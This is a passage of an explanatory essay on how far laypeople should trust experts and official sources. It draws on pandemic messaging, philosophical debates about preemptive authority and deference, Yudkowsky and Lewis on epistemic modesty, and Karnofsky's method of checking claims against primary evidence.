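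The evidence about masks was thin. A few trials of masks in everyday life, mostly against flu, had found no clear benefit. Officials turned "no clear benefit" into "not effective", a much stronger claim. Some apparently believed it. On 5 February Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious diseases, wrote in a private email that masks from a drugstore were not really effective at keeping out the virus. Private statements help to show what people believed, as they did with the tobacco companies, but Fauci's matched the public advice.

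The correction was also slow. By the end of January, doctors had reported that people without symptoms could spread the virus. This strengthened the case for masks, because people who feel well don't know to stay at home. The CDC took two more months to change its advice, and the World Health Organization (WHO) didn't recommend that governments encourage widespread mask-wearing until June.

Finally, officials wanted to save masks for hospitals. The Surgeon General's message in February also warned that health workers needed them, and Fauci acknowledged in June that the shortage had been a concern. The shortage was a good reason to ask people not to buy masks, but it wasn't evidence that masks didn't work. Officials could have said that they weren't sure whether masks would help the public and that health workers needed them more.

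Researchers still disagree about how much masks help. A large trial in Bangladeshi villages found that promoting them had a modest benefit, while a 2023 Cochrane review of the available trials was inconclusive. The officials would have been wrong to sound so certain even if masks had turned out to be useless.

### The World Health Organization and airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground. People who believed this had good reason to disinfect surfaces and keep a metre apart, but little reason to ventilate rooms.

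The mistake came partly from an old rule in medical textbooks that only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres stay in the air. Physicists who studied aerosols knew that much larger ones can float too. One person with mild symptoms had already attended a choir practice in Washington State on 10 March, and 52 of the other 60 people there became ill. The singers had also stood close together and shared snacks, so this outbreak couldn't settle the question, but it should have ruled out a denial as emphatic as the capitalised "NOT".

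The WHO's slowness to correct its mistake was worse than the mistake itself. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported a public appeal to recognise airborne spread. The WHO then accepted that airborne spread was possible in crowded indoor spaces, but didn't describe it clearly in its public advice until the spring of 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said when she left in 2022 that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

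There is less evidence that the WHO was trying to steer behaviour. Under many hospitals' rules, calling the virus airborne would have meant giving staff respirators, which were scarce, and some critics suspect this influenced the WHO. But its advisers kept defending the droplet theory in arguments with other scientists, which suggests they believed it.

When evidence is thin, readers should discount an official's certainty, especially about something new. If an institution is slow to correct mistakes, they should check the date of its advice and whether other countries' agencies have already changed theirs. When officials badly want people to do something, readers should be wary of any factual claim that helps persuade them.

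### Bounded distrust

A source that misleads people on some questions can still be reliable on others. In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a liberal who doesn't trust Fox News but sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage of people running. He thinks she should believe the report, because Fox slants its coverage but doesn't invent mass shootings. In his view, institutions often omit facts or present them misleadingly, but rarely assert a clear and specific falsehood that others could expose.

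His example from the other side is a *Washington Post* article that made Abraham Lincoln look like an admirer of Karl Marx. Its main evidence that Lincoln read Marx was that he read a newspaper that published Marx's work. It also mentioned a friendly reply to a letter from Marx's group, without explaining that the reply was little more than a form letter. Most of the article's statements were literally true, but a casual reader would have come away with a false belief.

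Alexander applies the same reasoning to scientists. He describes Swedish researchers who faced misconduct charges, which he thinks were politically motivated, after finding that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes. Yet criminologists didn't sign petitions saying the finding was false. Climate scientists, by contrast, say outright that humans are warming the planet. If experts avoid plain falsehoods even when they have a political motive, climate scientists' willingness to say this is evidence that it is true.

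Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wrote weekly reports on the pandemic, agrees with Alexander in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022) that institutions follow unwritten rules, that breaking some rules has worse consequences for them than breaking others, and that what they conspicuously avoid saying can be strong evidence. But he thinks Alexander is describing the rules of an earlier time. He believes that the rules mostly held in 1995 but that the consequences of breaking them had become much milder by 2022. He expects that if Fox did invent a suspect, it would call this a mistake and most people would forget it within weeks.

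He also warns that an institution may sacrifice its reputation if enough is at stake. He would still believe the Yankee Stadium report because it describes a specific physical event, everyone would soon know if it were false, and Fox isn't in the habit of inventing such things and gains nothing politically from this story. He would be less sure, about 95%, if a channel that favours gun control reported a shooting somewhere without showing footage.

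Argentina's price index supports Mowshowitz's emphasis on the consequences of lying. For years the government published specific, checkable numbers that were false, although anyone who bought groceries could see that something was wrong. It could do this because it controlled the statisticians and fined private economists who contradicted them. An unwritten rule against inventing facts depends on people being free to expose violations.

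The WHO's statement about airborne spread shows another limit of bounded distrust, which helps a reader detect dishonesty but offers little protection against sincere mistakes. The statement was unequivocal and specific, and the people who made it probably weren't lying.

Alexander admits that it is hard to work out which lines an institution won't cross, and suggests that people who can't do it may be safer trusting nobody. This advice is doubtful, because people who give up on official sources usually turn to sources that have even less to lose by being wrong.

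### How to read an official statement

Suppose a chemical plant leaks near a town's reservoir. The water agency might announce, "There is no evidence of a risk to health," or "We tested 40 samples on 3 May and all were within the legal limit." The first statement could be true just because nobody had tested the water. If the second were false, laboratory staff would know, and a journalist could find out by testing the water.

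An agency that has good test results will usually publish them, so a vague statement can be a bad sign even though it sounds reassuring. Imagine 1,000 such leaks, of which 900 leave the water safe. Suppose the agency publishes specific results in 90% of the safe cases. In the unsafe ones it invents good results only 1% of the time, and otherwise it says something vague:

| | Water safe | Water unsafe | Chance that the water is safe |
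|---|---|---|---|
| **Specific results** | 810 | 1 | 99.9% |
| **Vague reassurance** | 90 | 99 | 48% |

In this invented example, the agency almost never lies, yet its vague reassurance lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that the water is safe from 90% to 48%. In the first hours after a leak, a vague statement would be much weaker evidence of a problem, because the tests might not be finished.

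A resident who can't test the water herself can ask:

1. **What is the most specific claim in the statement?** "No evidence" may mean that the agency looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked.
2. **What stronger claim would the agency have made if it could?** If it reports on lead but the plant was storing solvents, she should ask about solvents.
3. **Who would know if the claim were false, and could they safely say so?** An independent laboratory is a better safeguard than employees who could lose their jobs.
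4. **Is the agency in a position to know?** It can measure today's water, but an honest agency can still be wrong about the effects of a chemical that hardly anyone has studied.

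## How far to change one's opinion

Before she saw the doctor, the woman with the cough thought she only had a cold, because she had no fever. Now the doctor tells her that she has pneumonia, and she accepts that the doctor is the better judge. She still has to decide how the missing fever should affect her opinion.

Philosophers give two main answers. Supporters of *preemption* think an authority's opinion should replace one's own reasons, so the patient should stop counting the absence of a fever as evidence. Their critics think the patient should treat the doctor's opinion as strong evidence and weigh it together with everything else she knows.

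The political philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption to explain the authority of law. A driver who accepts that authority stops at a red light even when she knows she is late, because she doesn't count being late as a reason to drive on. Zagzebski applies the same idea to belief.

### The argument from track records

Raz's main argument for preemption, which Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes before attacking it, runs roughly as follows:

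1. On a certain range of questions, a novice makes more mistakes than an authority does.
2. Suppose she makes up her own mind first and then gives some extra weight to the authority's answer.
3. When the extra weight brings her round to the authority's answer, she makes mistakes only as often as the authority does.
4. When she still disagrees, she goes on making mistakes at her own, higher rate.
5. So she can match the authority's record only by adopting its answer every time.

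Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which rats do better than people. Suppose a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, in random order. Rats learn to choose green every time, and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green only three-quarters of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that this shows at most that the novice should always end up with the authority's answer. She could do that without discarding her own reasons, by giving the authority's answer enough weight to always outweigh them. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that this works for yes-or-no beliefs but not for probabilities. If the doctor is 80% sure of pneumonia and the patient gives any weight to her lack of fever, her own estimate will differ from 80%.

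The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, thinks this difference would usually be a mistake. The doctor has probably considered the missing fever already, and knows better than the patient how much it matters. Some people with pneumonia have no fever, and the doctor's 80% should already allow for that. If the patient lowers the figure because she has no fever, she counts the same evidence twice.

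McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, doubts that Raz's idea of preemptive reasons can apply to belief. These are reasons about which other reasons to act on, and McMyler can't see what the equivalent would be for believing something. But on Grundmann's account, an expert's opinion undercuts one's own reasons for a belief, just as learning that a red lamp is shining on some objects undercuts their looking red as a reason to believe they are red.

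Grundmann limits his argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think any of three things:

- that she has evidence the expert lacks
- that the expert has relied on reasons from outside the field
- that the same evidence supports several equally rational answers

### Absurd and abusive experts

Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, and says that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient could reach this conclusion only by weighing the advice against what she already knows about pills. Zagzebski also says that people should always follow an authority, and it is hard to see how they could do that and still make an exception for crazy advice.

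Lackey worries even more about people who grow up in a cult or among white supremacists. They may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are their best guides, and under preemption they would then have to set aside the evidence against what the leaders teach. Jäger (2022) points out in *Epistemic Authority* that such leaders aren't authorities if an authority must actually know more than its followers. He admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong authority.

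Grundmann supports preemption but agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply fails, since a patient can't dismiss a doctor for a reason that counts for nothing. He proposes that an expert's opinion replaces only the layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's field. Laypeople can still use logic, knowledge from other fields and what they know about other experts' opinions. A patient who has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour can infer that other doctors don't prescribe that dose. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, a viewer can object that potatoes grow underground, where the wind is unlikely to pick them up.

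Grundmann tests this on eight absurd claims and finds that a layperson could reject six. The other two are versions in which the listener lives in an isolated community and can't find out what other experts think. He accepts that a patient there might rationally believe she should take the 4,000 pills. This is hard to accept, because doctors misspeak, joke and fall ill themselves, and even a patient with little experience of medicine could see that one of these is much more likely than the advice being correct.

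Grundmann is more persuasive when he argues that sounding absurd doesn't make a claim false. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres and lifted evenly all the way round, it would sit 1.9 metres off the ground, though most people expect almost no gap. (The extra length is 2π times the gap, and 12 divided by 2π is about 1.9.) Worsnip adds that Lackey's objection is weaker against a consensus than against one expert. It is hard to imagine most of a field's experts saying something obviously absurd, and if they did, a layperson might still have to accept it.

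Lackey raises a different problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). According to Hexsel, one of Lackey's examples is an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, he is making a claim about medicine. Lackey argues that preemption would require the patient to believe him and ignore her own evidence of an assault.

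Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an authority believes, and this doctor is lying. A patient with good reason to doubt his honesty hasn't learned his real opinion, so she has nothing to defer to. That seems right, but it means she has to judge the doctor's honesty first. To do that she must be free to use everything she notices, including things that seem medically odd.

### What each side gets right

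In the earlier example, the expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the novice is right on 65%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right about 83% of the time. They agree on 620 questions out of 1,000, and the expert is right on 585 of those, or about 94%.

The novice should therefore adopt the expert's answer whether or not she agrees with it, as Raz says. But if she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90% confident every time, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. The critics of preemption are right that her own opinion should affect how confident she is.

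The size of the effect depends on how good her judgment is:

| How often the novice is right on her own | Chance that the expert is right when they agree | Chance that the expert is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 90% | 90% |
| **65%** | 94% | 83% |
| **80%** | 97% | 69% |
| **95%** | 99% | 32% |

A novice who is right only half the time is guessing, so she can learn nothing from her own opinion, and preemption gives exactly the right figure. Worsnip thinks people in this position shouldn't even try to assess the evidence, and gives the example of someone with no technical training looking through climate data.

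Someone who is right 95% of the time should trust herself over an expert who is right less often. Few novices are that reliable in general, but many are on particular questions, such as whether 2 + 2 is 4. Lackey argues that people would therefore get better results by following an authority except when they know it is wrong than by always following it. Hexsel objects that laypeople can rarely know when an authority is wrong, and often feel certain when they are mistaken.

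Weighing works well only for people who know how good their own judgment is. Suppose a novice is guessing but believes she is right 85% of the time. When she disagrees with the expert, she will be about 61% confident in the expert's answer, though she should be 90%. Preemption may therefore be the safer rule for overconfident people, even though weighing is more accurate for people who know their limits.

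The figures also assume that the novice's mistakes are independent of the expert's. If the same things fool both, the novice's agreement is weaker evidence. In the extreme case it adds nothing, and 90% is the right figure throughout. Grundmann's argument is strongest in cases like this, where the expert has already taken everything useful from the layperson's evidence. But an expert can misread evidence, so a novice's separate reading may still be worth something.

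Arnon Keren, another supporter of preemption, points out a gap in Raz's argument, which Zagzebski discusses. Someone who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgment instead of choosing between their two answers. Suppose she particularly wants to avoid error, so she scores a true belief as 1, a false belief as −7 and no belief as 0. If she adopts all 1,000 of the expert's answers, she scores 900 − 700 = 200. If she adopts only the 620 she agrees with, she scores 585 − 245 = 340.

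Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that the novice will do best by suspending judgment whenever the expert does. She grants that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth might reasonably suspend judgment more often. In this example, the novice uses her own opinion to decide when to suspend judgment, so she would lose something by discarding that opinion.

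### Advice and understanding

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, more like personal trainers than oracles. A jury does this when it hears an expert from each side and weighs their testimony with the other evidence. An adviser should be able to explain her opinion and answer questions about it. Lackey imagines a cancer specialist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is the word of a competent colleague, who gave her no details. Matilda may well know the diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions.

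A novice may know too little to weigh an expert's explanation. Lackey answers that the novice can still weigh the evidence that the expert is reliable, and that this may be enough to settle the matter. This is a good answer, but it brings her view close to preemption in practice. She also says that when people can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, they can tell which one explains better or listens more carefully. Those are good reasons to talk to an expert but weak evidence that the expert is right.

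Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects that preemption leaves out understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons are good, which are bad and how much each one matters, rather than replace those reasons with "the teacher says so". Jäger calls this a "Socratic" account of authority, after Socrates, who helped people think about questions he said he couldn't answer.

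Grundmann replies that the pupil should pursue the two aims one after the other. She first believes what the expert says, then practises working out the answers herself, without relying on the expert's. Once she regularly reaches the same answers as the expert, she has become an expert and can rely on her own reasoning. This is sensible advice for a trainee doctor. But most patients will never become doctors, and they still benefit from understanding part of a diagnosis. For example, they can then tell when their symptoms no longer fit it.

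Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what follows if preemption is wrong, and in particular whether people might still have duties towards those who know more than they do, given that some authorities abuse their position. The arithmetic suggests that rejecting preemption changes less than it seems to. A novice who is right 65% of the time may keep her own reasons, but she still has to side with the expert on all 1,000 questions.

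### Adopting an expert's probability

For experts who give probabilities, philosophers have a simple formal account of what it means to treat someone as an expert. On learning the expert's probability for a claim, the listener adopts it:

$$P(p \mid \text{the expert's probability for } p \text{ is } x) = x$$

If a forecaster says that there is a 70% chance of rain, the listener should be 70% confident that it will rain.

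The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of people who might deserve this. A *database expert* has more information than the listener, while an *analyst expert* is better at reasoning from whatever information she has. If the forecaster knows everything the listener knows and more, he can simply adopt her figure. If she only reasons better, she may not know some fact *e* that he has noticed. He should then adopt the probability she would give if she took *e* into account:

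$$P(p \mid e \text{ and the expert's probability for } p \text{ given } e \text{ is } x) = x$$

Jäger retells a story that illustrates the difference. When the philosopher Józef Bocheński was training as a pilot, his instructor asked him to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, Bocheński decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet on the way to point B. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by way of C and D. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his own plane and took off, and Bocheński followed him. The instructor was clearly the better judge of flying, but Bocheński couldn't tell whether he had considered the reasons behind the plan.

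People can usually deal with this problem by talking to the expert. A patient who has just come back from abroad should tell her doctor about the trip and ask whether it changes the diagnosis, rather than adjust the diagnosis herself.

The simple rule of adopting an expert's probabilities fails if the expert isn't sure that she deserves to be followed. Suppose a listener wants to adopt the opinions of the best forecaster in the country, whoever that is. The best forecaster is Ann, but she is only 80% sure of that. Once the listener learns that Ann is the best, he can't adopt all of her probabilities, because he would then have to be only 80% sure of something he has just learned.

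Kevin Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker condition in their 2021 paper *Deference Done Better*. If the listener learns that the expert's probability is at least 70%, the listener's own probability should also be at least 70%. The same rule applies at every other level, and to "at most" as well as "at least". This solves the problem with Ann, because the listener can be 100% sure that she is the best forecaster, and 100% is at least 80%. The full condition also covers estimates of quantities, such as how much rain will fall.

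They prove that a listener meets the full condition exactly when he would be willing to make any decision using the expert's probabilities instead of his own. He still decides what he wants, but he expects to get at least as much of it by relying on her figures. This explains why deferring is valuable, but it sets a high standard. Suppose the novice who is right 65% of the time thinks a flood is coming, and the expert, who is right 90% of the time, puts the chance at 10%. Combining the two opinions gives about 17%. If sandbags are worth buying above a 15% risk, the novice should buy them, although he wouldn't if he used the expert's figure alone.

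### Whether to think it through alone

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer compares three ways for an ordinary person to approach a public controversy: adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgment, or assess the arguments herself and give no weight to the experts' conclusions. Teachers usually recommend the third, which Huemer calls critical thinking, but he argues that it is rarely the best.

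If the experts agree, someone who thinks the question through alone may end up in one of three positions. She may reach the experts' conclusion, which she could have adopted at once. She may reach a different one, which is probably wrong. Or she may reach none, and miss a belief that is probably true.

Huemer also imagines a student who, after passing a course in critical thinking, studies a hard question about the nature of morality and announces his answer. His professor wouldn't believe it just because he said so. Huemer asks why the student should trust his own reasoning if it isn't reliable enough to convince anyone else.

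The obvious compromise is to weigh one's own assessment along with the experts' opinions. Huemer accepts that an ideal reasoner would gain from this, but thinks real people, like the guesser who thinks she is right 85% of the time, give their own impressions too much weight, so they would gain very little and might lose a lot.

Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, replies that following Huemer's advice requires critical thinking, because people need it to find the experts and work out what most of them believe. This is true, but people can assess experts without assessing their arguments, and Huemer objects mainly to assessing the arguments. Vaidya adds that critical thinking has other benefits, and that even a beginner may think of a counterexample that the experts have missed. That is a good reason to send the counterexample to an expert, but a much weaker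 reason to believe that the experts are wrong before any of them has had a chance to answer.

Huemer allows some exceptions. Experts haven't studied most of the decisions in a person's private life, so she has to think about those herself. She may also do better alone if she has good evidence that bias has kept the experts from examining a question properly and that she is less biased than they are.

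### When experts are split

Huemer advises people to suspend judgment when the experts are divided. An amateur probably can't settle a question that people with more knowledge and time have failed to settle.

An even split among experts suggests that a question is unusually hard, which gives a novice reason to be less sure of her own answer. Ten independent experts who are each right 90% of the time would split evenly on only about 0.15% of yes-or-no questions, while ten who were guessing would do so on about 25%. If the ten are equally good, their opinions cancel out, leaving the novice with her own. But if they are doing little better than guessing, she has no reason to expect to be right 65% of the time, as she is on easier questions.

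As Huemer says, the more a novice minds being wrong, the less evenly the experts need to be divided before she should suspend judgment. If 80% of independent experts accept a claim, she has some reason to lean towards it, even if she doesn't believe it outright.

Experts who disagree about the main question usually agree about much else. Lackey notes, drawing on Goldman, that people who disagree about abortion mostly accept that the central issues include the mother's rights and whether a fetus is a person. Similarly, economists who can't agree whether a new tax will raise £2 billion or £4 billion may all be sure that it won't raise £40 billion. A novice who suspends judgment about the exact figure should still reject a politician's promise of £40 billion.

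### Acting on a warning one doubts

People often have to act before they know what to believe. Suppose the water agency warns that a chemical leak may have reached the taps, and a resident doubts it. Buying bottled water for the week would cost her £10, while she would pay £500 to avoid the illness that the chemical causes. Buying it is worthwhile if the cost is less than the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

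$$\text{cost of precaution} < \text{probability of loss} \times \text{size of loss}$$

The water costs a fiftieth of what she could lose, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 1 in 50, or 2%. She can think the warning is probably false and still have good reason to buy the water.

Even a mediocre source can change what someone should do without reversing what she believes. Suppose a resident would have put the risk that her tap water is dangerous at 1% without a warning, and an agency is three times as likely to issue a warning when the water is dangerous as when it is safe. A warning raises the risk to about 3%. She still believes that the water is safe, but she should now buy bottled water.

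If 100 residents in her position buy the water, they spend £1,000 in total and get a benefit worth £1,500, because three of them avoid an illness. The other 97 will find they didn't need the water, but they weren't foolish to buy it.

The rule has some limits:

- **The precaution may not work.** If it prevents only half of the illnesses, the risk has to be above 4%.
- **The precaution may have risks of its own.** Taking 4,000 pills an hour could kill someone, so a patient who believed the doctor should still get another opinion first. Grundmann suggests something similar, that a belief can be justified without being certain enough to act on. A patient who suspects that her doctor is abusing her has the opposite problem. Stopping the examination costs her little, so she can do it even if she thinks he is probably telling the truth.
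- **Someone may exaggerate the loss.** A dishonest source can make almost any precaution look worthwhile by describing a large enough disaster, so she needs evidence for the size of the loss as well as for its probability.

People have different things to lose, so it is often more useful to ask an expert how likely something is than what to do about it. If the resident's neighbour would recover from the illness in a day and pay only £200 to avoid it, he should buy the water only if the risk is above 5%. They can both accept that the risk is 3%, and he can reasonably drink from the tap while she buys the water.

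## When a non-expert may reasonably depart from the expert view

A resident can buy bottled water because of a warning she doubts without deciding that the experts are wrong. A non-expert who does think a whole field has made a mistake can be right only if something has kept the people in the field from finding or correcting it, and she can know she is right only if the same thing hasn't misled her too.

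She also needs a reason to think this disagreement is unusual. In the earlier example, the novice was right in only 17% of her disagreements with the expert.

### Who would gain by fixing the mistake

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who writes about artificial intelligence and decision theory, asks where experts are likely to leave mistakes uncorrected. He starts with the stock market, where outsiders should expect to do worse than the experts. Someone who thinks a large company's shares are 5% too cheap is almost certainly wrong. Thousands of professionals search for such errors, and anyone who finds one can make money by buying the shares, which also corrects the price. He compares the apparently mispriced share to a $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station and is probably fake or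 glued down.

Most of the world has no such mechanism. Yudkowsky suggests asking who would gain if somebody corrected the supposed mistake, and whether those people have the power to correct it. If they do, they have probably corrected it already. But if the people with the power would gain nothing, a mistake can last for years even when many people know about it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees in his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that an outsider's dissent can make sense in such cases, since even insiders who know the critic is right may be unable to act.

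Bad incentives can let a mistake survive, but they don't show that there is one. For example, an official may do the job well even with no bonus at stake.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example is Japan's central bank. In early 2013 he wrote in a draft that the bank was badly harming the economy by creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know this, since Japan's slow growth might have come from its ageing population, heavy regulation or low share of women in work.

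Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't worked out the criticism himself. He had read economists who blogged about it, especially Scott Sumner, and had seen some of them make correct predictions. He also didn't find it strange that the bank would persist in an expensive mistake, because its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew and nobody else could change the supply of Japanese money. Investors who saw the problem couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected it.

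That spring a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that Japan's inflation-adjusted output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%. He treats this as confirmation that he was right.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, except in the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. There was no lasting rise in inflation before 2022 either, although the bank was aiming for 2%. Barnett doesn't say the new policy was wrong. Sumner replied that share prices and falling unemployment suggested it had helped, but he thought Yudkowsky's claim that the old policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars was excessive.

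So Yudkowsky may well have picked the better economists, but he then misread the evidence that was supposed to prove them right. Nobel laureates and Ben Bernanke, who later ran the American central bank, had also criticised the Bank of Japan, and Japanese governments had pressed it to create more money. An outsider who sides with many economists against one committee takes a much smaller risk than one who rejects what nearly all economists believe.

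Yudkowsky says something similar in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017). He thinks finding the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than improving on a healthy field, just as picking the winner of a 50-kilometre race is easier than winning it. He expects a person to make a real advance on what a field knows perhaps twice in a lifetime, if at all. He thinks the same person might, about once a year, combine the work of several dissenting experts into a better answer to a problem of their own.

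He also warns that someone who finds broken incentives everywhere has learned nothing from looking. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, a particle their theory predicted, partly because he had read attacks on the state of theoretical physics. After they found it, he stopped making bets like that.

### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who researches biological risks, thinks people should hardly ever trust their own view over the experts'. He defends a strong form of *epistemic modesty*, in which people give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally good judge.

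Lewis's argument starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They look at the same tree and discuss all the evidence, but Adam is still 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is only 40% sure. A third person who knew nothing about trees would have no reason to favour either, so should settle on about 60%. Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the evidence is the same whoever is considering it. If Beatrice were the better judge, they should both end up closer to her figure. A novice who disagrees with a whole field should end up very close to the field's view.

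Many people accept this until they find a reason to discount the experts in front of them. Lewis's reply is to ask them, "How are you better?" He finds that outsiders apply their criticisms selectively:

- Political bias may distort what economists believe, but it distorts what amateur economists believe too, and the professionals still know more.
- Experts with a poor record of prediction may still have a better one than their critic.
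- An industry with bad incentives can still lean towards the truth. A drug company finds it easier to produce good results for a drug that works.
- Most cranks also have a story about why the experts won't listen to them.

Lewis grants that some contrarians are worth hearing. The best he knows of are right more often than chance would predict, but still less than half the time. If only 5% of challenges to a consensus succeed and 30% of one writer's do, a challenge from her is a good reason to re-examine the question, but someone who had to bet should still bet on the consensus.

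### Where each of them is stronger

Yudkowsky objects that nobody can be completely modest. Most people in the world believe in a god, so a modest atheist should move a long way towards their view. If he excludes these believers, he is using his own judgment about whom to trust, which modesty was supposed to replace. Lewis discounts most of them because they took their belief from one another, and he puts the probability of a god at about 10%. He admits that choosing and weighting the right experts can start to look a lot like judging the question itself.

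Yudkowsky's other objection is an analogy with dreaming. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake, and people spend about a third of their lives asleep. If someone's only evidence were that he thinks he is awake, he would have to allow about a one in three chance that he is asleep. But he can also use how detailed and orderly his surroundings are as evidence. Yudkowsky concludes that a person may likewise use what he knows about his own reasoning, even though cranks also think well of theirs. This counts against the view that all confident people should treat themselves as average. It is a weaker objection to Lewis, who allows adjustments for knowledge and past accuracy and only asks for evidence of them that an outsider would accept.

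Lewis has the better case when many competent people have studied a question and agree on the answer. A novice who has found an apparently decisive objection should assume that the experts have heard it. Lewis gives the example of students who learn in their first economics course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. A survey of 38 leading economists, all of whom had taken that first course, found them about evenly divided on the question.

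Yudkowsky has the better case when few people have studied the question, or when an institution's decision differs from what its own field believes. His wife had severe winter depression that an ordinary light box didn't relieve, though a trip to sunny Chile did. He found no studies of much brighter indoor light, so he spent about $600 on 130 bulbs, and her symptoms largely went away. One patient can't show that a treatment works, and he says he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably for others. But he wasn't contradicting an expert consensus, the bulbs were cheap and fairly safe, and he could see the result within one winter.

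### When an argument replaces its author's standing

Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) describes a situation in which a novice can mostly disregard who is speaking. Suppose Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a teenage delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener should believe Barry far more readily. But if both give full technical arguments that are equally good, all the references check out, and the listener can follow every step, Barry's reputation should make very little difference.

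This happens because an expert's opinion is a sign of evidence that the listener can't see. The truth leaves evidence, and the evidence convinces the expert. Someone who has all of the evidence and can judge it no longer needs the sign:

$$P(p \mid \text{argument and expert's opinion}) = P(p \mid \text{argument})$$

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and, when on, makes the path slippery 90% of the time. If we know only that it is night, the probability that the path is slippery is 9%. Learning that the sprinkler is on raises the probability to 90%, and also learning that it is night doesn't change it further.

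The equation holds only for a complete argument that the listener can assess, and Yudkowsky says that in practice nobody can do without authority entirely. A good authority is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and judging the strength of a step in the argument may take thirty years of experience. One reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that experts rarely publish their full case, and that what they publish is often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky added that people who try to check all the evidence on global warming will do even worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust.

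A novice can completely check only short arguments that need no outside knowledge. If a surveyor makes a mistake in addition in his estimate of £30,000, the homeowner can correct it, however well qualified he is. She can also check whether a report contains what he claims it does. But she can't check his argument that the clay under her house has shrunk, so she still needs to know how good a surveyor he is.

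### Checking a few claims thoroughly

A novice can check some claims, even if not all of them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021) occasionally suspending trust in everyone and tracing one claim back to the original evidence.

He did this with the claim that handing out insecticide-treated bed nets is a cheap way to prevent deaths from malaria. A respected review of trials had found that the nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect. Karnofsky read the review and many of the trials behind it, some of them old and hard to find. He learned that:

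- in some trials, staff had visited homes every day or every week to make sure that people used the nets, which charities don't do
- the last trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now give out
- mosquitoes might since have become resistant to the insecticide
- some "data" showing that malaria fell where people received nets were estimates that assumed the nets worked

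He and his colleagues then looked for evidence on how people use the nets today, and concluded that about 60% to 80% use them properly, much as in the trials. The original claim held up, but with more doubt. He says this was one of the better outcomes, and that most charity claims hold up less well.

This takes so much work that Karnofsky still takes 99% of his beliefs on trust. The main benefit is learning whom to trust about the rest. A reader with one free weekend could use a smaller version on a website or an author:

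1. Pick a few claims that matter to the author's case. Picking only the ones that look wrong would make any author look bad.
2. Trace each claim to its primary evidence, such as the original study, the full speech or the raw figures.
3. Ask whether the evidence supports the claim as the author stated it, and whether anything important has changed since.
4. Use the results to decide how far to trust the author's other claims of the same kind.

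Even five claims can be informative. Suppose that a careful author's claims hold up 95% of the time and a careless author's 60% of the time, and that the reader begins by thinking that this author is equally likely to be either:

| Claims that hold up | Chance of this for a careful author | Chance of this for a careless author | New probability that the author is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 of 5** | 77% | 8% | 91% |
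| **4 of 5** | 20% | 26% | 44% |
| **3 of 5** | 2% | 35% | 6% |

One failed check leaves the reader about where she started, but two are a good reason to read someone else. An author who is careful about quotations may still be careless about statistics, so the result of a check applies best to similar claims. Karnofsky also advises looking for people who respond thoughtfully on the part the reader has studied, rather than people who agree with her conclusion, because a beginner may have misunderstood that part.

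### Distrusting the feeling of being convinced

Most people who reject an expert view have heard an argument that convinced them, but haven't traced anything to its source. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) explains why finding an argument convincing can be very weak evidence that it is right.

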